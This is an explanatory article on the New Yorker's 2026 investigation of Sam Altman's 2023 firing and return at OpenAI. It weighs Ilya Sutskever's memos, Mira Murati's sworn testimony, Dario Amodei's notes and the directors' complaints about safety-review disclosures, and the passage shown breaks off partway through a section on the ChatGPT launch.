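# The New Yorker's 2026 account of Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI and his return

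## OpenAI's board, the five days in 2023 and the article

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The only reason the directors had given publicly was that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them, and they gave no examples. In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by the reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who begin with those five days and try to supply the missing examples.

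Much of the dispute makes sense only in light of an unusual feature of OpenAI: its directors did not answer to its investors.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The founders did not want Google, a business with shareholders to satisfy, to build AGI first.

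Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million. By 2019 it wanted billions, mainly for computing power, and it set up a for-profit arm to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) called this arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, and anything above the ceiling went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was a hundred times their investment.

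The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a published statement of its principles, came first, even at the expense of some or all of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman recommended these arrangements to Congress in May 2023, testifying that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." Legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees later used his testimony in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), which opposed a plan to end the nonprofit's control.

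A majority of OpenAI's directors could add or remove board members and dismiss the chief executive. The directors also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, a decision with large financial consequences because Microsoft's contract gave it no rights to AGI technology. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose, so *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the firing, slightly overstates the board's independence when it describes the board as answerable only to itself. But no investor could outvote the directors, and Microsoft, which had a minority stake in the for-profit arm, had no seat on the board.

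The directors had the final say over who ran OpenAI, but no comparable control over whether the staff would stay or investors would keep paying for the computers. The agreements to put the Charter first had not yet been tested with several hundred people's shares at risk.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests, and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the shares when the change took effect and still appoints the company's directors. Of the six people on the board in November 2023, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo sit on the Foundation's board today.

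### The people

The old board, meaning the board that dismissed Altman, had six members:

- Sam Altman, chief executive, who had earlier run the start-up incubator Y Combinator.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president of the company and chairman of the board.
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute.
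- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were the independent directors, who did not work at OpenAI or hold shares in it. A majority of the six-member board was four, so they needed one insider's vote, and Sutskever joined them. Three other outside directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. A board of nine would have needed five votes for a majority.

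Two people outside the board matter almost as much:

- Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who ran its research, product and safety work.
- Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main financial backer.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

Dates follow California time.

- **Friday 17 November.** Sutskever tells Altman on a video call that the board has dismissed him. OpenAI (2023) announces the decision, names Murati interim chief executive and says that Brockman will give up the chairmanship but keep his job. Brockman resigns within hours.
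- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors press for Altman's return, and the directors discuss it.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices. The directors instead appoint Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place.
- **Monday 20 November.** Nadella announces that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft. Shear promises an independent investigator and a report within 30 days, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, a count that 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) gives in a Chinese report drawn from Bloomberg. Sutskever signs too.
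- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening, by then 22 November on the East Coast, OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return under a new board: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo.

OpenAI's employees came to call the firing and return "the Blip". The name comes from the Marvel superhero films, as Business Insider's *OpenAI employees call Sam Altman's ousting 'The Blip'* (2024) explained, relaying a report in The New York Times. In the films, half of all living things vanish in an instant and come back five years later. The joke reflects the view of people who saw the firing as a glitch and the return as putting things right. The other common label, "boardroom coup", was in the headline of Oreskovic's *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023) as early as 18 November. It also suggests that the firing was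 illegitimate, which is a strange way to describe a majority of directors using a power that the company's rules gave them.

### The article

The New Yorker published the investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", online on 6 April 2026. It ran to 16,000 words, according to Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast episode recorded after publication. Farrow, a contributing writer at the magazine, is best known for his reporting on the film producer Harvey Weinstein. He and Marantz, a staff writer, worked on the piece for about 18 months.

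Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people. Farrow told The Verge in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the real number was "well over a hundred", but they chose to print the lower figure after wondering whether the higher one would look petty. They also spoke to Altman at length. Farrow said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had more than a dozen conversations with him, counting the final fact-check, correcting the figure of six given by David Remnick, the magazine's editor.

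On the day of publication, Farrow posted a thread on X listing documents that included "never-before-disclosed internal memos" and more than 200 pages of papers related to a close colleague. The thread is quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The people who compiled the memos included Sutskever and Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who left and co-founded the rival company Anthropic, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever prepared his set, about 70 pages on Altman and Brockman, for the independent directors in the autumn of 2023.

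These papers are probably the most valuable thing in the article. People who describe a boardroom fight two or three years later know how it ended, and that may have changed what they remember. A memo from October 2023 was written before the firing, so hindsight could not have affected it. But Sutskever wrote his to persuade the directors, so the memos are excellent evidence of what information the directors had when they voted, and weaker evidence that the information was true.

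People in Silicon Valley had wondered for years what Sutskever saw, and whether some hidden discovery explained the firing. "There is not one smoking gun," Marantz told Remnick. He reasonably argued that if the memos had contained one simple damning fact, it would have come out long before. He and Farrow found an accumulation of smaller episodes that, in the eyes of Sutskever and others, showed that nobody should trust Altman with this technology.

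A case built from many episodes is harder to judge than one that rests on a single decisive piece of evidence. No one document or rebuttal can settle it, so each episode has to be weighed separately. The case also depends heavily on selection, since almost anyone who has run a company for years could supply material for an unflattering list. Farrow told The Verge that he left out some incidents because Altman's side persuaded him, or because a true detail would have seemed sensational. He also spent months investigating lurid allegations about Altman's private life that Altman's rivals had been circulating, found no corroboration, and reported that. These choices don't prove the remaining episodes, but they suggest that he wasn't printing whatever would hurt Altman.

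The sources had interests of their own. Amodei runs a direct competitor, and Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. Farrow also noticed that people were very wary of being quoted at the start of the 18 months, but by the end some were openly calling Altman a liar. They may have found the courage late, or they may have waited until Altman looked less certain to win. Farrow leans toward a harsh version of the second explanation and attributes the long silence largely to cowardice. The article also includes Altman's responses. He disputes several of the events and does not recall others, as International Business Times UK notes, and he attributed some of the trouble to wanting to please people and disliking conflict. Farrow told Remnick that he did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain.

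The magazine has a connection too, because its owner, Condé Nast, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Remnick disclosed the deal during the radio interview. If it influenced the article at all, it probably did so in Altman's favour.

### What earlier accounts had established

The outline of the story was already known by April 2026. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati had taken concerns about Altman's management to the board before the firing. Two months later, in a podcast interview, Toner became the first of the directors who fired Altman to explain the decision at length. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and that two executives had come to the directors with complaints and screenshots. She was defending her own vote, but her claims were specific enough that they could be checked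 against later accounts.

In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published a detailed reconstruction of the events by its reporter Keach Hagey, excerpted from *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey describes how the directors came to distrust Altman and then could not persuade the company's executives and employees that he had to go. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* followed that spring. Hao had been reporting on OpenAI since 2019, and she drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

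The remaining source is the court case Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission after duping him into donating $38 million, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). Since the case depended on whether those leaders had been honest about the mission, lawyers questioned the main figures in the firing under oath, first in depositions (testimony taken before a trial) and then in an Oakland courtroom in April and May 2026.

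The court began unsealing papers in late 2025, including Sutskever's deposition. More evidence came out at the trial, including Murati's recorded testimony, which the court played on 6 May, a month after the article appeared. Farrow and Marantz could not have shaped their account to fit her testimony, so it serves as a check on their work. Although the testimony was given under oath, lawyers chose the questions for their own purposes. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit conversion undone, while OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported.

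Farrow credits Hagey and Hao for what they had found. He told The Verge that there was still no definitive understanding of the "actual alleged proof points", or of why they had stayed out of public view for so long. His article and the earlier accounts agree on a good deal, but they may not be independent confirmations. Only four directors voted to remove Altman and only a few executives brought them complaints, so matching accounts may come from the same person.

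## The memos Ilya Sutskever sent to the directors

The memos show how several accounts of the firing can lead back to one person. Ilya Sutskever wrote them, but most of his material came from Mira Murati, as he said in a deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, who wanted Altman out of the company, questioned him first and concentrated on how serious the accusations were. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then went through the same pages and asked how Sutskever knew each thing, and quite often he answered that Murati had told him.

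### A request for screenshots

Sutskever was talking to the independent directors about Altman before anyone asked him for documents. Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that Toner, in video testimony shown at the 2026 trial, described the moment Sutskever first confided some of his concerns as a starting point for the decision to remove Altman. After some of these conversations, one of the directors asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo, but he could not remember the date or the exact words, and he said all three might have asked together.

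By then the directors had heard Sutskever's opinion that Altman lied to his executives and undermined them, and had told Sutskever that it worried them. They asked him for screenshots to support the accusation, not to find out whether it was true, and he treated the request that way and did not seek Altman's side. He testified that he was "pretty careful" about what he included in the memos and that he wanted to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence.

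He also wanted the directors to fire Altman. He had been considering it for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he did so for months. In the deposition, however, the year refers to how long he had been thinking about Altman's removal, and the request for screenshots came only after his talks with the directors.

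Sutskever sent the finished memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Sending it to the full board would have meant sending it to Altman and Brockman, the two men he was accusing. He told Molo that he limited the recipients because his discussions had been only with the independent directors, and because he feared that if Altman learned of those discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

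Sutskever sent the memos by disappearing email, which recipients can open only for a limited time, because he worried the memos would leak. When Molo asked what harm a leak would do, Sutskever called it "a generalized concern" and did not elaborate. He thought he had probably shown the final version to Murati but did not definitely remember doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI.

The secrecy is understandable, because Altman was good at lobbying and would have had time to lobby the directors if he had discovered that they were collecting evidence against him. But neither he nor the other executives whose conversations Sutskever described could correct a document they had never seen.

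Sutskever also sent the directors a second memo, about Brockman. Musk's lawyers did not have it at the deposition, which ended in an argument about it. Sutskever's lawyer acknowledged that his legal team had a copy and said the other side had never asked for one. Molo replied that he would take the matter to the judge.

### The accusations

Sutskever's memo on Altman began with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of", and the first item was "Lying", according to a summary of the New Yorker article in the technology newsletter Tech Brew. Molo had read the same passage aloud at the deposition, including the next two items, which were undermining Altman's executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view.

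He then described each episode under its own heading. One section covered what Altman had told Murati about the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Another was titled "Pitting People Against Each Other". A third, more than thirty pages in, was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback".

"Subtle" is an awkward word in an accusation because it tends to mean that the evidence could be read another way. Sutskever included a written review that Murati had given of Altman, and discussed the presence of Diane Yoon, OpenAI's head of human resources, at meetings between Murati and Altman. A personnel chief who attends meetings after a subordinate has criticised the boss may well be there to put pressure on the subordinate, but this is also a fairly ordinary precaution when two executives are not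 getting on. Yoon could have told the directors something about why she was there, but Sutskever had not spoken to her.

One episode supposedly contained nearly everything on the opening list. It involved Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. In Sutskever's summary, Altman had lied, undermined both Murati and Sutskever, and set Pachocki against Sutskever. This is one of the few parts of the memo where Sutskever had witnessed some of the events. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever answered that Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run."

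Whether that was lying depends on details he did not give. If Altman gave the two men incompatible assurances on the same afternoon, it is hard to call that anything but lying. But he might have changed his mind between conversations, or spoken so vaguely that each man heard what he hoped to hear. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived it as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were close to harassment, and Eddy moved on without an answer.

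The charge that Altman undermined people is easier to support, because it does not depend on his intent. Two senior researchers with different ideas of who runs what will get in each other's way even if nobody meant to deceive them. Sutskever also made this practical complaint in the memo, writing that Altman's behaviour was causing a loss of trust and productivity, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's report from the trial.

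Farrow came to a similar view of Altman's character. He told Remnick in the WNYC Studios interview that Altman works out what the person he is talking to wants, says he wants it too, and often believes it as he says it. If Farrow is right, "lying" is not quite the right word for some of these episodes, but the directors would still have been supervising a chief executive whose statements they could not rely on. Under oath in May 2026, Altman called them "misunderstandings". He said that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that some of the specific accusations were new to him, according to ABC7 News.

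### What was new in April 2026

Much of this was public before the article appeared. Murati's approach to the board had been known since March 2024. Sutskever's remark that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button" for AGI, the most quoted line of the affair, was in print by the spring of 2025. Marantz said in the radio interview that he and Farrow quote it. Fortune (2025) noted that Karen Hao had published it in The Atlantic, along with Murati's 2023 comment to staff that she did not feel comfortable about Altman leading the company to AGI.

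Sutskever's deposition then disclosed the memos' opening charge, several of their headings and Murati's role as the main source. Newspapers covered it well before the New Yorker article. Calcalist, an Israeli business daily, reported Sutskever's testimony about the breakdown of trust and his part in the firing. Anyone who had read the transcript by the end of 2025 knew roughly what he had accused Altman of and how he had gone about it.

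Farrow told Remnick that the memos had never been made public. This was true of the documents themselves, but their gist was already public. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that Farrow and Marantz had the underlying material, about seventy pages of messages from Slack, the company's internal chat system, and human-resources documents. In the deposition, the lawyers picked passages that served their clients, and the transcript includes Sutskever's headings but very little of the text beneath them. The messages are a real advance on the deposition because reporters who have them can compare a heading with its evidence.

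Farrow and Marantz count about seventy pages, but the memo on Altman that Molo and Eddy used, Exhibit 19 in the deposition, ran to 52. Sutskever wrote the memo on Brockman separately. It is unclear why the page counts differ.

### Murati's evidence, at second hand

Eddy's questions made the memo much less credible. She went through it with Sutskever item by item, asking where each claim came from and whether he had checked it with the people who would know.

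| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
| Stripe, the payments company, had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman misled Murati about the DSB's review | Murati's screenshots | Jason Kwon, the OpenAI lawyer whose opinion was at issue |
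| Altman retaliated after Murati's feedback | Murati's written review of Altman, among other material | Yoon |

The Y Combinator claim is the weakest of these. Lightcap told Murati, Murati told Sutskever, and Sutskever told the directors, on the second page of a document arguing for Altman's dismissal. It is also one of the most damaging, because it makes complaints about one company look like part of a lifelong habit. Tech Brew notes that Altman maintains Y Combinator never fired him. Sutskever had done nothing to settle the question, and the directors could not have settled it from his memo.

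When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed what Murati told him. His answer is rather surprising, because he could have said he was afraid of tipping Altman off, which would have been consistent with the disappearing email.

Some of this is unfair to Sutskever. He was a scientist preparing a document for directors who had the authority to investigate, and he did not present it as a finished inquiry. At several points he suggested people for them to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder of OpenAI's research staff. He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. When Eddy asked about Peter Welinder, another man the memo named as a witness, Sutskever did not know of any director who had spoken to him.

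The memo included text messages between Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever believed he had received from Murati. A screenshot of a message shows what someone typed, even if a critic of Altman passed it on, but neither Sutskever nor the directors could see what she had left out. Murati's recollections of what other people had said are much weaker evidence. Sutskever put both kinds of evidence in one document, and a reader in a hurry could easily have given them the same weight.

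In 2025 Sutskever told Eddy that he had learned from this "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge should be an invitation to investigate further. He was conceding that he had been more certain about the safety review than he had reason to be, but he was not retracting his view. Eddy had just asked whether he had since learned facts that changed it, and he had answered no.

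Sutskever also stood by the memos at the trial. On 11 May 2026, Reuters reported, he confirmed the charge of a "consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. His financial interest in OpenAI makes this testimony more believable, because it gave him good reason not to tell a jury that the company's chief executive is a liar. He told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November, and he had said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He isn't a disinterested witness, though, because he also runs a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion according to Calcalist. He almost certainly believed what he wrote, but that doesn't make his sources more reliable.

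### What Murati said under oath

Murati's own testimony, which the court heard five days before Sutskever testified, partly addresses the problem. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." She also said that he created chaos, at times deceived her and others, pitted executives against one another, and undermined her role as technology chief, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

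These are very nearly the charges on the memo's first page, but Murati's testimony doesn't independently confirm them, because the memo was assembled largely from her own files. Her testimony is still stronger evidence than the memo. In 2023 the directors read Sutskever's version of what she had experienced, and in 2026 she described it herself under oath. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth in a statement about legal clearance, in connection with the safety review, she answered "no". Unlike Sutskever, she is a firsthand witness to what Altman said to her. She can offer only what Lightcap told her about the Y Combinator story, so swearing to it would add little.

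The directors may not have noticed how much of their evidence came from one person. The testimony suggests that the two executives in Toner's 2024 account were Sutskever and Murati. If so, the board had two accusers, but most of the screenshots Sutskever provided came from Murati. Sutskever also had his own experiences to report, and the directors could question Murati directly, which would have made his carelessness matter less. How thoroughly they questioned her therefore matters more than anything he failed to check.

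Murati also gave testimony that was very awkward for the directors. She said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. After the firing, she pressed the board for a fuller justification, and she said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Both were under oath, and possibly neither was lying. People can complain about a boss for months, and even talk about how much better things would be without him, without wanting anyone to act on it. Or Murati may have supplied the evidence, seen the company start to collapse, and come to remember her position in 2023 as milder than it was. Her remark to staff about not being comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI fits the second explanation slightly better. The first is simpler, though, and fits with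 her taking some of her complaints to Altman himself in the written review.

On either reading, Murati, the executive who knew the complaints best, has sworn that she did not want the outcome Sutskever was using them to obtain. The directors therefore could not infer from a thick file of her screenshots that she was on their side, though the complaints may still have been true.

### Dario Amodei's notes

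The article's other large set of papers, the 200-odd pages connected with Dario Amodei, is older. Amodei was a vice-president of research at OpenAI until 2020, and Tech Brew describes the pages as notes he took while there. In them he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

Amodei's notes add a grievance about a safety commitment. He had wanted OpenAI's Charter to include a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely and would hand over its own resources to help. The clause was meant to keep two laboratories from cutting corners in a race to finish first. Protecting it was Amodei's main safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's investment in 2019. As the deal was closing, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary.

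A promise to merge means very little if the main investor can forbid the merger. The episode also differs from most of those in Sutskever's memo because its central fact, whether the contract gives Microsoft a veto, does not depend on anyone's impression of Altman. It is still debatable whether Altman hid the term from Amodei or merely accepted it to get the money.

In the WNYC Studios interview, Farrow also described a confrontation from the same period, citing an account from someone who was there. Altman called in Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, and accused them of being too political and of working against him. They brought in the executive Altman had named as his source. The executive denied saying it, and Altman then denied having named the executive.

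If that account is accurate, it is stronger evidence than the Pachocki episode. Altman could have changed his mind between conversations with two researchers, but he could hardly have changed his mind about what he had said a few minutes earlier in front of the same people. There may still have been confusion over the exact words, which is common in heated meetings, and the account depends on the memory of someone who was in the room.

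As the head of Anthropic, Amodei has an obvious interest in the matter. His company's rivalry with OpenAI is so intense that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). After the firing, OpenAI's old board also approached him about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, according to Palazzolo in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that he did not know which side had made the first contact and that the talks ended almost at once.

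But Amodei wrote the notes before Anthropic existed, so he can't have written them to damage a competitor. Rivalry could still have influenced whether and when reporters got them, and which pages they got. The notes are also unlikely to be neutral, because Amodei was in a struggle over who would run OpenAI's research, and a person in that position tends to record the other side's offences more carefully than his own.

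Sutskever's memo also covers that struggle, under "Pitting People Against Each Other". He wrote that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and that Altman would not take a firm position on either demand. The same section includes an allegation, which Sutskever again got from Murati, that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against her. Sutskever's heading for the research dispute, "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", listed him as a party to it. He told Eddy that he did not know Dario Amodei's exact conditions, but his sense was that they had been unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

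Sutskever's complaint here is about indecision, so it is weak evidence that Altman set people against each other. But Sutskever and Amodei had been on opposite sides of the quarrel and had no reason to coordinate their stories, and both came to blame Altman. Their agreement is stronger evidence than Murati's agreement with a memo made from her own screenshots.

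## What the directors said they had been misled about

Sutskever and Amodei complained mostly about how Altman treated his colleagues. The independent directors had their own complaints about things he had told them or failed to tell them, some going back almost a year before Sutskever sent them anything. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner, testifying at the 2026 trial, said there was "no one single cause" for the firing. She said the directors had seen a pattern related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight."

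Much of the sworn evidence about that pattern predates the trial. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reported that Toner, McCauley and Murati all gave depositions in 2025, and that the court unsealed parts of them in early January 2026. The New Yorker article appeared three months later, so Farrow and Marantz could have read some of this testimony while they were still working. That makes Murati's recorded evidence a weaker check on their account than its date in court suggests.

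Several of the complaints involve the Deployment Safety Board, and it is hard to say how serious they are without knowing what that panel did.

### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

The fullest public description of the DSB is in a statement that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government about three weeks before the firing, ahead of an AI safety summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process in 2021, when no law required such a process. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a new model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into a product.

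Once a model crossed a threshold, staff at the two companies prepared a file for the panel. It recorded how they had looked for, measured and tried to reduce risks, including by attacking the model to see what it could be made to do and, where appropriate, by having outsiders test it. The review also covered the model's capabilities, which developers often do not fully know when they finish training. Microsoft then ran its own second review of the finished product, where engineers can add filters and limits that the bare model lacks.

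In her deposition, Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Nobody had a reliable test for whether a model was safe, so the DSB's approval could not prove that it was. A missed review also did not make a harmless model dangerous. Both companies on the DSB wanted to sell the models it was reviewing.

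The DSB was still worth having, because it forced the people who wanted to launch a model to show their evidence to someone else first, and it left a written record. But it was not a committee of OpenAI's directors, who heard about its decisions from management unless they asked for the papers. A director who wanted to know whether a model had passed therefore depended heavily on Altman's word.

### The GPT-4 features

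In the winter of 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one. This is Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. According to International Business Times UK, Farrow gave a similar account in a thread on X, writing that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had not approved the most controversial features.

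Farrow's version is slightly worse for Altman, because in it the missing approvals were the ones that mattered most. The two accounts are probably not independent, since Toner asked for the records and both accounts must come from her or someone she told. But this complaint depends less on memory than almost any other, because the DSB's work produced paperwork. If Altman said there were three approvals and the records show one, he told the directors something false, and the remaining question is why he did so.

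Altman may have been careless. OpenAI was launching ChatGPT and preparing GPT-4 that winter, and a busy chief executive could confuse features that a panel was considering with features it had approved. People recalling a meeting months later can also easily forget the difference between "approved" and "on course for approval". Altman's general defence under oath was that the accusations were misunderstandings. This is less convincing here than in the quarrels over who ran research, because a panel's decision on a feature is fairly simple to report correctly. He also had good reason to be careful, because he knew the features were controversial.

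The directors objected to what Altman told them, and that objection would hold even if the DSB had approved the other two features the following week.

The directors also did not act on it at the time, and almost a year passed before they fired him. Toner explained the delay in her 2024 podcast interview. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), published in Fortune, reports her saying that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", until all four directors who fired him concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Her account is plausible, and people usually come to distrust a colleague this way. It also means that the directors accepted his explanations when he gave them and only later decided they had been lies. Readers would need to know what the explanations were to judge whether the directors were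 right to accept them or right to reject them later.

### The test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on members of the public in India, as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, before the DSB had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee came forward. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan recalled the reversal in a letter asking Altman about OpenAI's safety practices.

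At the trial, the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell cited the episode as a failure of the safety process. She did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have processes people could rely on everyone to follow, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's own company xAI. That comparison is a good point against Musk, but it doesn't address the complaint about India.

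Campbell's argument is sensible, because companies that follow a review process only when a model looks dangerous have already decided the question the review exists to answer. The Indian trial involved real users, and by Microsoft's own description the DSB was supposed to review models before "downstream deployment" as well as before their first release, so calling the trial a test rather than a release is not a strong defense.

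However, it was Microsoft that deployed the model, and Microsoft had helped write the rules. Hagey faults Altman only for not telling OpenAI's directors about it. How bad that was depends on when he found out. If he knew while he was briefing them on the safety of GPT-4, his silence is hard to excuse. If he learned of it much later, he could have seen it as a partner's old mistake, though he should probably still have mentioned it.

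Microsoft was not very forthcoming either. Its statement to the British government listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review. That could be true, because the panel could have reviewed GPT-4 between the Indian trial and the general release. But an official who read that Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment" would have been unlikely to guess that Microsoft had given GPT-4 to the Indian public first.

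### GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. It was debatable whether the model needed to go to the DSB. The panel's thresholds concerned capability, and a cheaper version of a model it had already reviewed arguably did not cross a new one. But engineers had changed the model, and changed models sometimes behave unexpectedly. A lawyer's opinion would have carried some weight, and Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need a review.

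Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. In her deposition, she called this a "misalignment" between the two men, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

"Misalignment" is milder than the "no" she gave when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth. It could describe an ordinary misunderstanding, in which a lawyer says that a review is arguably unnecessary and an impatient chief executive hears that it is unnecessary. Her "no" leaves much less room for that explanation, although she was asked about her understanding, not about what Kwon had actually said to Altman. Only Kwon and Altman know that first-hand, and Kwon is still a senior executive at OpenAI, so he has reasons to be careful about how he describes it.

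Sutskever had no such doubts in 2023. He included the episode in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Two years later, Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he did not know. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," and added that he had thought he did at the time.

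Sutskever's admission is startling, because he had used the episode to argue for Altman's dismissal. It weakens the accusation less than it first appears to, because the heading was about Kwon's opinion. If Altman invented legal advice, he did so whether or not the panel later reviewed the model. But Sutskever's memo can't be used as evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety review, because he did not know whether it had.

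The directors also learned of this conversation secondhand, through Sutskever's memo or from Murati herself. It mattered to them because Murati ran OpenAI's safety work, and someone in that job who cannot trust the chief executive's report of what the lawyers think has to double-check what he says. Murati saw it in much the same way, testifying that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her ability to do her job.

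### The launch of ChatGPT

The best-known of the directors' complaints came from Toner, who said in the 2024 interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated it under oath, saying that she had seen screenshots of the new chatbot there. She does not seem to have been very surprised to learn of the November 2022 release that way. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

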